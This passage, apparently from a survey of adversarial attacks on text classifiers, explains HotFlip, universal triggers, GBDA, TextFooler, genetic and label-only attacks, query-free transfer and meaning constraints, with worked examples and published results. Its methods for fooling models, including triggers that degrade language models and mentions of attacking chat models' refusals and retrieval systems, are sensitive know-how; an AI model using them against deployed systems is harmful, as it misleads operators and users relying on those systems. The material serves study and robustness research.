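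Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried the rule on whole words. To preserve the meaning, they required each replacement to have a similar vector to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. With one or two swaps, the attack fooled the model on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the constraints may not explain the whole drop, but a gradient can't help much when hardly any of the permitted edits would fool the model.

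The rule is still in use. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents that mislead the language models that retrieve them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to edit a model's output so that other models learn less from it. Researchers have also used gradients to attack translation models and to rank words by importance.

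### Where the estimate goes wrong

The HotFlip score is an estimate, and it can be wrong if the loss curves sharply between two words. Suppose the loss for a vector (a, b) is 0.5a − b − b². At (1, 0) the gradient is (0.5, −1), as before, and the loss is 0.5. At (0, −1) the loss is 0. The score for swapping the first vector for the second is 0.5, which means an estimated increase of 0.5, but the swap lowers the loss by 0.5.

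A Taylor approximation is most accurate near its starting point, but a replacement word's vector may be far away. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models mishandle, therefore considers only tokens whose vectors are near the current token's. Roth and colleagues point out that the approximation also assumes the rest of the text stays fixed. If an attacker changes three words using a single gradient, the estimate for each word does not account for the other two changes.

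Su and colleagues measured how often the estimate is right when attacking models that search for relevant passages. The token with the best estimated score was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found a weaker signal in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, when searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model rather than for errors. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, higher-ranked ones were hardly more likely to bring any improvement, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The estimate also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

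Attackers therefore tend to use the gradient to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one and keep the one with the best actual loss. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a classifier of toxic comments. Ordinary HotFlip with a beam of ten needed an average of 4.5 character changes to alter the model's answer. A version that checked many more candidates with the model needed 3.2, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

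The attack's success also depends on which candidate replacements it checks. Some later versions of HotFlip pick one position at random and check the best candidates there. Su and colleagues instead checked the top five candidates at each of 30 positions, which takes the same number of model calls as checking 150 at one position. On one search model, this helped a planted passage reach the top 20 results for more questions, raising the share by about 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another.

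### One trigger for many inputs

The attacks described so far create a new edit for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for one short sequence that causes errors when added to almost any input. Such a trigger is easy to share, and its users don't need access to the model.

Wallace and colleagues choose a wrong label ỹ and look for the trigger t that minimizes the average loss for that label over many texts x:

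minimize over t: average over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here f(t; x) is the model's output when t comes before x. The search works like this:

1. Start with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the" and add it to a batch of texts with the same true label.
2. Compute the gradient for each trigger word, averaged over the batch.
3. Use the HotFlip rule to list the best candidates, for example 20, for each position in the trigger.
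4. Go through the positions from left to right, measure the real loss of the candidate triggers on the batch, and keep the best few.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Averaging keeps the search from settling on a word that works in only one review. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking small gradient steps and rounding to the nearest word, but that method converged more slowly.

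They banned words with a clear sentiment from the triggers for film reviews, since adding "awful" to a positive review could change its correct label. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell further as triggers got longer, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

Triggers also worked on question answering. With one trigger containing "new york" in front of each passage, a model answered exactly "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. A model that had not been used in the search for the trigger gave that answer only 5.9% of the time. That figure rose to 30.7% when Wallace and colleagues used two models instead of one to search for the trigger.

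The most extreme results came from textual entailment. On pairs where the first sentence implies the second, one model's accuracy fell from 89.49% to 0.03% when "nobody" was added to the start of the second sentence. Adding "no" reduced another model's accuracy on such pairs to 2.26%. In the training data, "nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions, and the first model had evidently learned to rely on this. Picking words with such associations worked nearly as well as the gradient search.

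These results reveal a weakness in the models, but not all of the altered inputs are clear adversarial examples. A glowing review still reads as positive with "zoning tapping fiennes" added, but it is much less clear what "nobody a man is outdoors" means, or whether "a man is standing in a park" still implies it.

### Triggers that read like normal text

Readers and simple filters can easily spot a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) produced more natural triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. Much like Zhao and colleagues' latent-space attack, their method adjusts a random vector that a neural network turns into a phrase. They followed the gradient of the classifier's loss, keeping the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point so that the phrases stayed fairly natural. They ran the search from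 256 starting points and chose a trigger that balanced damage against fluency.

One trigger from the newer method, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", cut an LSTM's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. A trigger of the same length from Wallace and colleagues' older method cut it to 2.85%. People judging individual texts rated 44% of those with the newer method's triggers as natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unedited text.

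Fluent triggers can also have their own meaning. In the entailment task, one of Song and colleagues' triggers described women taking a photo the previous month and reduced accuracy on implied sentences to zero. But if the first sentence doesn't mention such a photo, it no longer implies the second once the trigger is added, so the model's changed answer may have been correct.

This problem is worse in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper used grammatical patterns and a language model to make triggers read better, and reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. One trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens with those words is no longer plainly positive, so the drop to 4% is weak evidence of poor robustness. The paper's baselines support this reading, since randomly sampling triggers and keeping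 the most damaging, without using gradients, reduced accuracy to 11%, almost as low as the 9% from Wallace and colleagues' method. Taking a gradient step and rounding to the nearest word left accuracy at 68%.

### Finding triggers without a task

Researchers later used gradient-guided token search against chat models' refusals. Others have recently looked for triggers that make a language model worse at ordinary tasks. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026), Wu, Feng and colleagues found such triggers without using correct answers, test scores or the victim model's gradients.

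Wu and colleagues first recorded the victim model's most probable first token in response to each of about 15,000 instructions. A smaller language model then generated phrases to add to the instructions, and a phrase scored well if it made that first token much less likely. They used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model to generate higher-scoring phrases. They chose the best phrase for each victim model before running any tests, then added it unchanged to every question.

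Scores fell by an average of 40.2 percentage points across nine benchmarks and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average fall ranged from 20.5 points for Llama 3.1 to 66.5 for Qwen2.5. Wallace and colleagues' original method barely affected the same models, whose scores rose by an average of 0.4 points. In a sample of the new errors, most of Qwen's answers had become extremely short, while nearly all of Mistral's were off-task.

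It is harder to tell whether the triggers left the correct answers unchanged. Handwritten additions, such as requests for caution or a different format, lowered scores by 12.1 points, and some of that drop may come from models following those requests. The new triggers could lower scores partly in the same way. Wu and colleagues plan to share them only with vetted researchers, so most readers won't be able to check. All four models date from 2024, and the result may not hold for much stronger ones.

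### Optimizing probabilities instead of words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces another gradient-based attack, GBDA. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and optimizes those probabilities. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow their gradient directly.

This requires a model input that also changes gradually. Suppose one position has a 70% chance of being "good", whose vector is (1, 0), and a 30% chance of being "fine", whose vector is (0, 1). GBDA can give the model the weighted average, (0.7, 0.3). No word has that vector, but the model can still compute a loss and a gradient for it. Replacing a choice between separate items with a smooth blend is called a continuous relaxation.

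A blend that fools the model is of little use if no actual sentence does. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which produces random blends that lie close to single tokens. If θⱼ is the adjustable score of token j, its weight in the blend is

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ) / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, each g is random noise and T is a temperature. Leaving out the noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27% when T is 1. When T is 0.1, the first gets over 99.99%. The noise lets different tokens win in different draws, and those with higher scores win more often.

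GBDA then adjusts the scores to minimize

attack loss + λ₁ × (lack of fluency) + λ₂ × (difference in meaning)

The attack loss falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the true label's by a set margin, after which only the fluency and similarity terms matter. The fluency term uses the probability a language model assigns to the text. The similarity term uses BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the token in the edited text whose context-dependent vector is closest. Both terms are soft penalties, so a large enough reduction in attack loss can outweigh them, whereas a normal constraint would reject a bad edit outright.

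The last step turns the probabilities back into text. GBDA draws up to 100 complete texts and stops at the first one the model gets wrong. It needs several tries because the blends only approximate real text. Guo and colleagues also converted each sample to ordinary text and tokenized it again, since this can change the tokens. For example, "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed, which made little difference to the results.

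GBDA cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, well below its accuracy under BERT-Attack. It took about 20 seconds per example, roughly as long as BERT-Attack. GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and it must store a score for every vocabulary entry at every position. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) later used a different method, based on gradient projection, to attack the same kind of model.

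GBDA's soft penalties didn't always preserve the correct answer. In one entailment example, the first sentence says pesticide levels should stay below official limits where these exist, and the second says there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The new answer is at least defensible, because the edit removed the denial that had caused the contradiction.

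An attacker can also optimize the probabilities on one model and try the sampled texts on another. Guo and colleagues optimized them on GPT-2, then attacked the BERT news classifier using only the labels it returned. The classifier's accuracy fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries per text.

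## Attacks that can only query the model, or not even that

Most attackers outside a research lab have no access to gradients. Many can only query the model for scores or labels, and some can't query it at all. The less an attacker can learn from the model, the more the attack depends on how it searches through possible edits.

### How many texts there are to search

If each of W words can either stay the same or take one of T substitutes, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of possible edited texts as

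(T + 1)ᵂ − 1

where the 1 stands for the unedited original. A text of 10 words with 8 substitutes each has 9¹⁰ − 1 = 3,486,784,400 edited versions. At a thousand queries per second, it would take about 40 days to try them all.

Practical attacks try a tiny share of these texts and use the model's outputs to choose which to try next. If the model returns probabilities, attacks usually score each text as 1 minus the probability of the true label, so a higher score means lower confidence in the correct label.

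### Greedy search and beam search

Plain greedy search tries every permitted change to a single word, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats from there. In the 10-word text, the first round takes 10 × 8 = 80 queries. There can be up to ten rounds, so the number of queries grows with W² × T, which is 800 here. If each word can change only once, later rounds have fewer words to try and the maximum is 440. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the number of queries grows with text length than for predicting an exact count.

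Greedy search can choose the wrong change. Suppose one substitute for a word lowers the probability of the true label to 60% and another lowers it to 70%. Greedy search takes the first, even if no later change can get that version below 52% and the second substitute would have reached 45% when combined with a swap elsewhere.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b best texts after each round, whereas greedy search keeps only one (b = 1). With b = 8, it would probably have kept both versions. The number of queries rises to b × W² × T, or 6,400 for the 10-word text.

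### Ranking the words first

Word importance ranking needs far fewer queries because it doesn't reconsider every word in every round. The attacker measures each word's influence once, then goes through the words in order of influence, trying all the substitutes for one word before moving to the next. The number of queries grows with W × T, which is 80 for the 10-word text, plus about ten for the ranking.

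Attacks differ in how they measure influence:

- **Deletion:** TextFooler removes the word and records the change in the model's score.
- **Masking:** DeepWordBug replaces the word with an "unknown" token instead, which keeps the length of the text the same.
- **PWWS weighting:** PWWS masks the word, then multiplies the change in score by the largest gain that any of the word's substitutes achieves. An influential word with no useful synonym therefore drops down the list.

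PWWS has to test every substitute before it can rank the words, which cancels much of the saving in queries. In 8 of the 15 settings that Yoo and colleagues tested, it made more queries than plain greedy search. Ranking can also increase the number of queries on very short texts. In their attack on a BERT entailment model with WordNet synonyms, plain greedy search averaged 19 queries per success, while ranking by deletion averaged 30.

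### One sentence through TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. The example below follows the TextFooler algorithm, but the probabilities, similarity scores and substitute lists are invented.

The text is "A charming and funny film", and the classifier gives it a 96% probability of being positive. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
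|---|---|---|
| charming | 71% | 25 points |
| funny | 80% | 16 points |
| film | 94% | 2 points |
| and | 95% | 1 point |
| A | 96% | 0 points |

This takes six queries, including one for the full text. If a deletion had changed the label, TextFooler would have added the rise in the new label's probability to the deleted word's importance. TextFooler then drops very common words, which leaves "charming", "funny" and "film".

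For "charming", TextFooler looks up the nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings, taking at most 50 and only those with a similarity of at least 0.7. Suppose it finds "delightful", "lovely", "quaint", "charm" and "seductive". The part-of-speech check removes "charm", which is a noun, and the sentence encoder rejects "seductive". With the other three substitutes, the classifier gives the original label probabilities of 95%, 90% and 62%. None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "quaint", which lowers the probability most, and continues with "A quaint and funny film". If no substitute had lowered the probability, it would have kept "charming".

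For "funny", three substitutes pass the checks:

| Substitute | Probability of "positive" | Similarity to the original text |
|---|---|---|
| amusing | 57% | 0.93 |
| comical | 44% | 0.91 |
| laughable | 21% | 0.84 |

Two of these change the label to negative. TextFooler now picks the one most similar to the original, even though "laughable" lowered the probability of the positive label more. The new text is "A quaint and comical film", which the classifier labels negative with 56% probability. The attack took 12 queries and did not change "film". Most readers would probably still call the review positive, although "quaint" is fainter praise than "charming".

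In the paper's text, the similarity check compares each candidate with the original, but in its pseudocode, the check compares each candidate with the latest edited version. Under the second rule, small losses in similarity could add up to a large one.

TextFooler needed between five and eight queries per word against BERT. It averaged 166 queries per film review of about 20 words and 4,403 per news article of about 885 words.

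Jin and colleagues tested the value of ranking by changing words in random order instead. BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews was 68.3% with random order and 11.5% with ranking. But they held the share of changed words constant, so the random version couldn't make up for poor choices by changing more words. When Yoo and colleagues let it keep changing words, its success rate was within five percentage points of ranking by deletion in 12 of 15 settings, though it changed more words on long reviews. Ranking therefore seems to matter more for keeping the number of edits low than for finding an adversarial example.

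### Searching with a population

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a whole population of edited texts at once. It works like this:

1. Make 60 versions of the text, each with one changed word. The attack picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It finds up to eight neighbours, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
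2. Query the model with each version, and stop if the best one succeeds.
3. Copy the best version into the next generation unchanged. To make each of the others, pick two parents, with better-scoring versions more likely to be chosen, and take each word from one parent or the other at random.
4. Change one more word in each new version and return to step 2, for up to 20 generations.

The third step can combine useful edits from different versions of the text. If one version has "quaint" for "charming" and another has "comical" for "funny", their offspring may have both. The step can also produce a text that breaks a constraint, because two edits that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. Yoo and colleagues note that the original code didn't check for this, so they added a check to theirs.

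The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews against an LSTM and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. Repeating only the single-word step succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. On entailment, where the sentences to be edited averaged nine words, the genetic algorithm succeeded 70% of the time. Morris and colleagues kept the population of 60 and the 20 generations in TextAttack's version of the attack.

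With p versions and g generations, the number of queries grows with g × p × T. For the 10-word text, that is 20 × 60 × 8 = 9,600 queries, or 4,800 with the language model's limit of four substitutes. The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula because each version changes only one word per generation.

SememePSO uses particle swarm optimization, which also keeps a population. In each round, the attack considers every single-word change to each version of the text and samples one. It then copies into each version some words from the best text in that version's history and some from the best text found so far in the whole population. Considering every word multiplies the number of queries by W, giving g × p × W × T, or 96,000 queries with the same settings.

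The next table lists these formulas alongside the average number of queries per successful attack that Yoo and colleagues measured when they attacked BERT with WordNet synonyms. The short texts are film reviews of about 20 words, and the long ones are Yelp reviews of about 150 words.

| Search method | Growth in cost | 10 words, 8 substitutes | Measured, short reviews | Measured, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
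| Ranking by deletion | W × T | 80 | 40 | 238 |
| Plain greedy | W² × T | 800 | 69 | 1,480 |
| Beam of 8 | b × W² × T | 6,400 | 303 | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 9,600 | 1,063 | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 96,000 | 2,078 | 28,971 |

The measured counts are mostly far below those calculated from the formulas because a search stops as soon as it succeeds. The genetic algorithm needed about eight times as many queries on the long reviews, even though its formula doesn't include length, probably because longer texts need more changed words and so more generations. Judging whether the methods that use more queries find enough extra adversarial examples to justify them requires comparing the methods over the same search space.

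### A genetic attack from 2026

Researchers are still working on genetic attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* introduces GAversary, which differs from the 2018 attack mainly in its substitutes and constraints. It hides the chosen word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate which vector would fit the gap, and picks substitutes whose counter-fitted embeddings are closest to that estimate. Each starting version of the text has up to five changes instead of one. GAversary sets no limit on part of speech or similarity.

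The study compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, a synonym attack that uses gradients to rank words. These are the results against BERT:

| | Unattacked | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, film reviews | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| Words changed | – | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Queries | – | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| Accuracy, news stories | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
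| Words changed | – | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Queries | – | 123 | 27 | 218 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most on both datasets. Against a small convolutional network (an older classifier that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time), it cut accuracy on film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%. But the comparison can't show that the genetic search was responsible, because GAversary also had looser constraints and changed far more words. In one film review it changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping", and in another it changed "the screen" to "per screen", although its rules exclude words such as "the". A stricter check would have rejected some of these edits. The paper's description of its settings also gives 60 texts and 20 generations, while its parameter table gives 20 texts and 30 generations.

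### When the model returns only a label

All the searches so far depend on small changes in probability. A decision-based attacker can't see these changes, so it can't rank the words or tell which of two failed edits came closer to succeeding.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, got around this by working backwards. Their attack starts from a heavily edited text that already fools the model and moves it back towards the original. In symbols, it looks for the text x′ that will

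maximize S(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x)

where S is the similarity between the two texts. The attacker calculates S with their own sentence encoder, so they get a detailed score without using any queries. They need the model only to confirm that each new text still fools it.

The attack has three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to a limit of 30% of the words.
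2. Put each original word back separately and see which restorations leave the model fooled. Make these restorations one after another, starting with the one that gives the highest similarity, and stop before the correct label returns.
3. Improve what is left with a genetic algorithm that scores texts by their similarity to the original. It restores more words or swaps in closer synonyms, and discards any text that no longer fools the model.

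On long film reviews, the texts that fooled BERT had 20.1% of their words changed after the first stage and an average similarity of 0.60. The second stage, which restores words, brought these figures to 6.0% and 0.80, and the genetic algorithm then brought them to 3.1% and 0.89. The second stage is the simplest and accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the genetic algorithm took at least five times as long.

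The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on these reviews to 1.1%, even though it had less information than TextFooler. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% and changed almost twice as many words. However, Maheshwary and colleagues compared the attacks on accuracy, words changed and grammar, not on queries, and their genetic algorithm could run for up to 100 generations. They also set no minimum similarity, although they discarded texts with more than 25% of the words changed.

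Some of the successes are doubtful too. In one example, the first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence. BERT's answer changed from "implied" to "neither", which is arguably correct for the altered pair.

### Getting by with fewer queries

Later label-only attacks mostly keep the random start and try to return to the original text faster. *HQA-Attack* argues that the genetic algorithm needs so many queries because it maintains a large population and easily gets stuck. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues point out that real services usually limit the number of queries, which earlier attacks had ignored.

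TextHoaxer (2022) represents the edits as a matrix, with a row for each word that records how far its vector has moved. It then adjusts the matrix to keep the whole text similar, keep each substitute close to its original word, and leave as many words as possible unchanged. It uses gradients, as a white-box attack does, but has to estimate them from labels. LeapAttack (2022) makes such estimates by the Monte Carlo method, trying random changes and averaging the results. It switches back and forth between real words and vectors so that the estimate stays based on texts the model can read.

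HQA-Attack avoids estimating gradients. It restores as many original words as it can, then decides on an order for the rest and improves them one at a time. For each word, it tests an intermediate synonym to find a promising direction, so it doesn't have to query every synonym. If three attempts to improve a text fail, the attack returns to one of the text's last few versions.

*TextHacker* (2022) describes an earlier attack, TextDecepter, that begins by looking for the most significant sentence in a text and then looks for the critical word within it.

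### LBA

LBA, a label-only attack from July 2026, is designed for very small numbers of queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that earlier attacks waste queries because they settle one word at a time and don't return to it. LBA starts from the same kind of random edit and restores some words, but can then revisit any of the remaining changed positions:

1. Pick one of those positions at random and try a random synonym there.
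2. Estimate how promising the new text is, without querying the model.
3. Reject the text or accept it, with more promising texts more likely to be accepted. Query the model only about accepted texts.
4. If the text fools the model, restore any original words that it doesn't need.

The estimate is the product of two numbers. One depends on how often changes at that position have appeared in successful texts so far, so it improves as the attack goes on. The other measures quality, with half its weight on reducing the number of changed words, a quarter on similarity and the rest on grammar and fluency. Acceptance is partly random, so LBA sometimes accepts a less promising text, which helps it avoid dead ends. The method adapts Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution too complicated to sample directly.

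Guo, Zhong and colleagues set three query budgets for each of four datasets, guided by TextFooler's average query count. The budgets were 50, 100 and 150 queries for short film reviews and 400, 700 and 1,000 for long ones. The table shows the results against BERT with the smallest budgets. OpenAI's GPT-4o language model labelled both the original texts and LBA's successful edits.

| Texts | Budget | LBA success rate | TextFooler success rate | Words LBA changed | GPT-4o correct on originals | GPT-4o correct on LBA's texts |
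|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 91.5% | 66.2% |
| News stories | 100 | 78.0% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 32.2% | 8.2% | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 40.3% | 4.2% | 93.3% | 91.9% |

With the largest query budgets, LBA's success rate was between 87.7% and 99.6%. The other label-only attacks had the same success rates because they used the same random start as LBA, and that step determines whether an attack succeeds. LBA improves on them by finding better texts with the remaining queries. On long film reviews with the smallest budget, it changed 4.2% of the words, while the other four label-only attacks changed between 14.1% and 22.9%.

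The large lead over TextFooler also comes from the random start, which can change many words at once. TextFooler uses its first queries to rank words, and its sentence encoder rules out many substitutes. With 50 queries and a 20-word review, it can test only a few.

The GPT-4o results are good for the three sets of longer texts, but GPT-4o gave the original label to only two-thirds of the edited short film reviews. The edits may have changed the meaning, or they may have caused GPT-4o to misclassify the reviews too. Ten volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of a sample of short reviews edited with a budget of 100 queries, which suggests that many no longer clearly expressed their original sentiment. If only two-thirds of LBA's successes on short reviews are valid, its real success rate on them is about 60%, not 91%. GPT-4o also reported fully understanding only 38% of these reviews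 and 16% of the edited news stories.

LBA also worked against language models that Guo, Zhong and colleagues used as classifiers. With 50 queries per short film review, it succeeded 89.6% of the time against LLaMA 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a GPT-4o model. It changed 19.8% of the words to fool the GPT-4o model. All three models are now old, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

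### Attacks without any queries

Adversarial examples sometimes transfer between models. For example, texts that GBDA optimized on GPT-2 fooled BERT. An attacker who can't query the victim model at all can therefore train a substitute, use full access to it to create adversarial examples, and send them to the victim.

Synonym attacks made against one film review classifier don't transfer very well to others. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the long reviews that Jin and colleagues had edited with TextFooler to fool a convolutional network, close to its normal accuracy of 90.9%. Their entailment examples transferred better, with models correctly classifying between 49% and 68% of the texts made to fool another model. Maheshwary and colleagues' label-only examples sometimes transferred even better. The entailment model InferSent correctly classified only 38.5% of those made against BERT,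 compared with 58.2% of TextFooler's.

*Q-FAKER* (2025) rewrites text instead of swapping words. Its substitute is GPT-2, an old language model from OpenAI, with one added layer that classifies text. The researchers train only this layer, which has about 1,000 parameters, on a dataset that covers the victim's task but comes from a different source. An earlier query-free attack, CT-GAT, needs far more preparation because its generator has 406 million parameters and trains on about 1.5 million adversarial examples.

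Q-FAKER keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write a new ending. Before each new token, it calculates how GPT-2's internal state would have to change to increase the added classifier's error, and adjusts the state ten times in that direction. It then chooses the token from a mixture of the adjusted and normal probabilities:

p(token) ∝ p_normal(token)^(1 − λ) × p_adjusted(token)^λ

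The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The researchers set λ to 0.97, so the adjusted probabilities dominate. Q-FAKER produces one text per input and gets one attempt.

Against BERT classifiers, the attack succeeded 54.6% and 43.3% of the time on two datasets for detecting sensitive company information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% of the time on two spam datasets. *Q-FAKER* compares these results with those of query-based attacks limited to ten queries, and TextFooler scored zero on all four datasets. TextFooler's zero isn't very informative, because it needs more than ten queries just to rank the words of a 20-word sentence.

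In a second, fairer test, the researchers let the other attacks query a BERT model without limit, then tried the resulting texts on a convolutional network. On one of the sensitive-information datasets, 64.6% of Q-FAKER's texts fooled the network, compared with 33.8% of BERT-Attack's and 6.8% of TextFooler's. On a set of toxic comments, Q-FAKER and BERT-Attack tied at 49.4%.

Rewriting half of a text makes it harder to preserve the correct label. On two toxicity datasets, the edited texts had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.53 and 0.57. Human judgments were more favourable on a sample of sensitive-information texts. People labelled 82% of the edited versions correctly, compared with 84% of the originals, and rated how well the meaning survived at 3.84 out of 5. But in one of the paper's examples, Q-FAKER changed a sentence saying that two people were part of "enrons office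 of the chairman" to say they were in "the same enrons group". If their position was the sensitive part, the rewrite removed what the detector was supposed to find.

An attacker using Q-FAKER also needs to know what task the victim model performs and to have suitable training data. These requirements are easy enough to meet for a public spam filter, but harder for a system whose purpose or categories the operator keeps secret.

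## When an edited text still means the same

No program can directly check whether an edit has left the correct answer unchanged, so attacks use constraints based on something easier to measure, such as the angle between two vectors. The number of reported successes that are real errors depends on how well these measures work.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds. To illustrate each kind, they edit Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a way that breaks the constraint.

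| Constraint | What it requires | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The edited text means the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Character overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader wouldn't suspect a change | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

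An edit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Changing "summer" to "winter" in a Shakespeare sonnet keeps the line grammatical and alters only four letters, but it changes the meaning. Using "gonna" keeps the meaning but looks odd in the sonnet, because the word was first recorded in 1806.

The purpose of the attack determines which constraints apply. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. Whether a sentence looks suspicious depends on the setting, since one that looks normal in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

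Even a perfect meaning constraint wouldn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Swapping "why" for "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but it can change the correct label if the classifier distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. More often, an edit changes the meaning but not the correct label, as when "a dull film" becomes "a silly film" and the review is still negative.

### Edit distance and cosine similarity

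Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It suits attacks that use misspellings, and it is computed exactly, so no text can cause a wrong count. But it doesn't measure meaning. "The film is now showing" is one edit away from "The film is not showing", while "film" is five edits away from "movie".

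Constraints on meaning mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some attacks set a maximum distance between the vectors instead of a minimum similarity. Morris and colleagues show that the two rules are equivalent if every vector has length 1, because then |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A minimum similarity of 0.9 is then the same as a maximum distance of √0.2, or about 0.45.

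The main weakness of comparing single words by their vectors is that each word has the same vector in every context. A sentence encoder takes in the whole text, but a single changed word can then have little effect on the similarity score. Suppose an encoder added up the word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Replacing k of n words with unrelated ones would give a similarity of (n − k)/n. One swap would give 0.9 in a ten-word sentence and 0.995 in a 200-word review. A minimum similarity of 0.98 would therefore block every swap in the sentence but allow any four in the review.

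Real encoders are more sophisticated, but Morris (2020) notes in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that a single swap also affects their scores less as the text gets longer. TextFooler deals with this by comparing only a 15-word window around each swap.

### Texts that fool the constraint

Encoders also miss changes in meaning in short texts. In one of Morris's entailment examples, the first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side. The attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93. The victim model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the attack counts this as a success. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, because the encoder enforcing the similarity constraint made the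 mistake.

Morris tested similarity constraints by running two attacks at a range of thresholds. The first replaced words with synonyms from WordNet to try to fool a classifier. The second replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. As the threshold drops, a good constraint allows many synonym attacks to succeed before it allows many antonym attacks to.

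Morris summarized this as a score from 0 to 1 and compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token. The encoder scored higher in all nine combinations of victim model and dataset. With BERT as the victim model, both measures had mediocre scores: the encoder led by 0.730 to 0.590 on entailment but only by 0.383 to 0.382 on short film reviews.

Earlier tests on ready-made sentence pairs gave mixed results. On ordinary question pairs, the encoder scored 0.827 and BERTScore 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, BERTScore scored 0.662 and the encoder 0.608. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and the encoder at judging larger ones. The antonym attack always changed at least three words, so its results provide little evidence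 about single swaps such as "good" for "bad".

### Fluency and grammar

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so fluent text usually has low perplexity. Attacks can apply the same idea to a single word. Morris blocked any replacement whose log-probability under GPT-2 was at least 2 lower than the original word's, which means it was at least about seven times less likely. This check doesn't protect meaning, since replacing "sitting" with "standing" changes what a sentence says but leaves it about as fluent.

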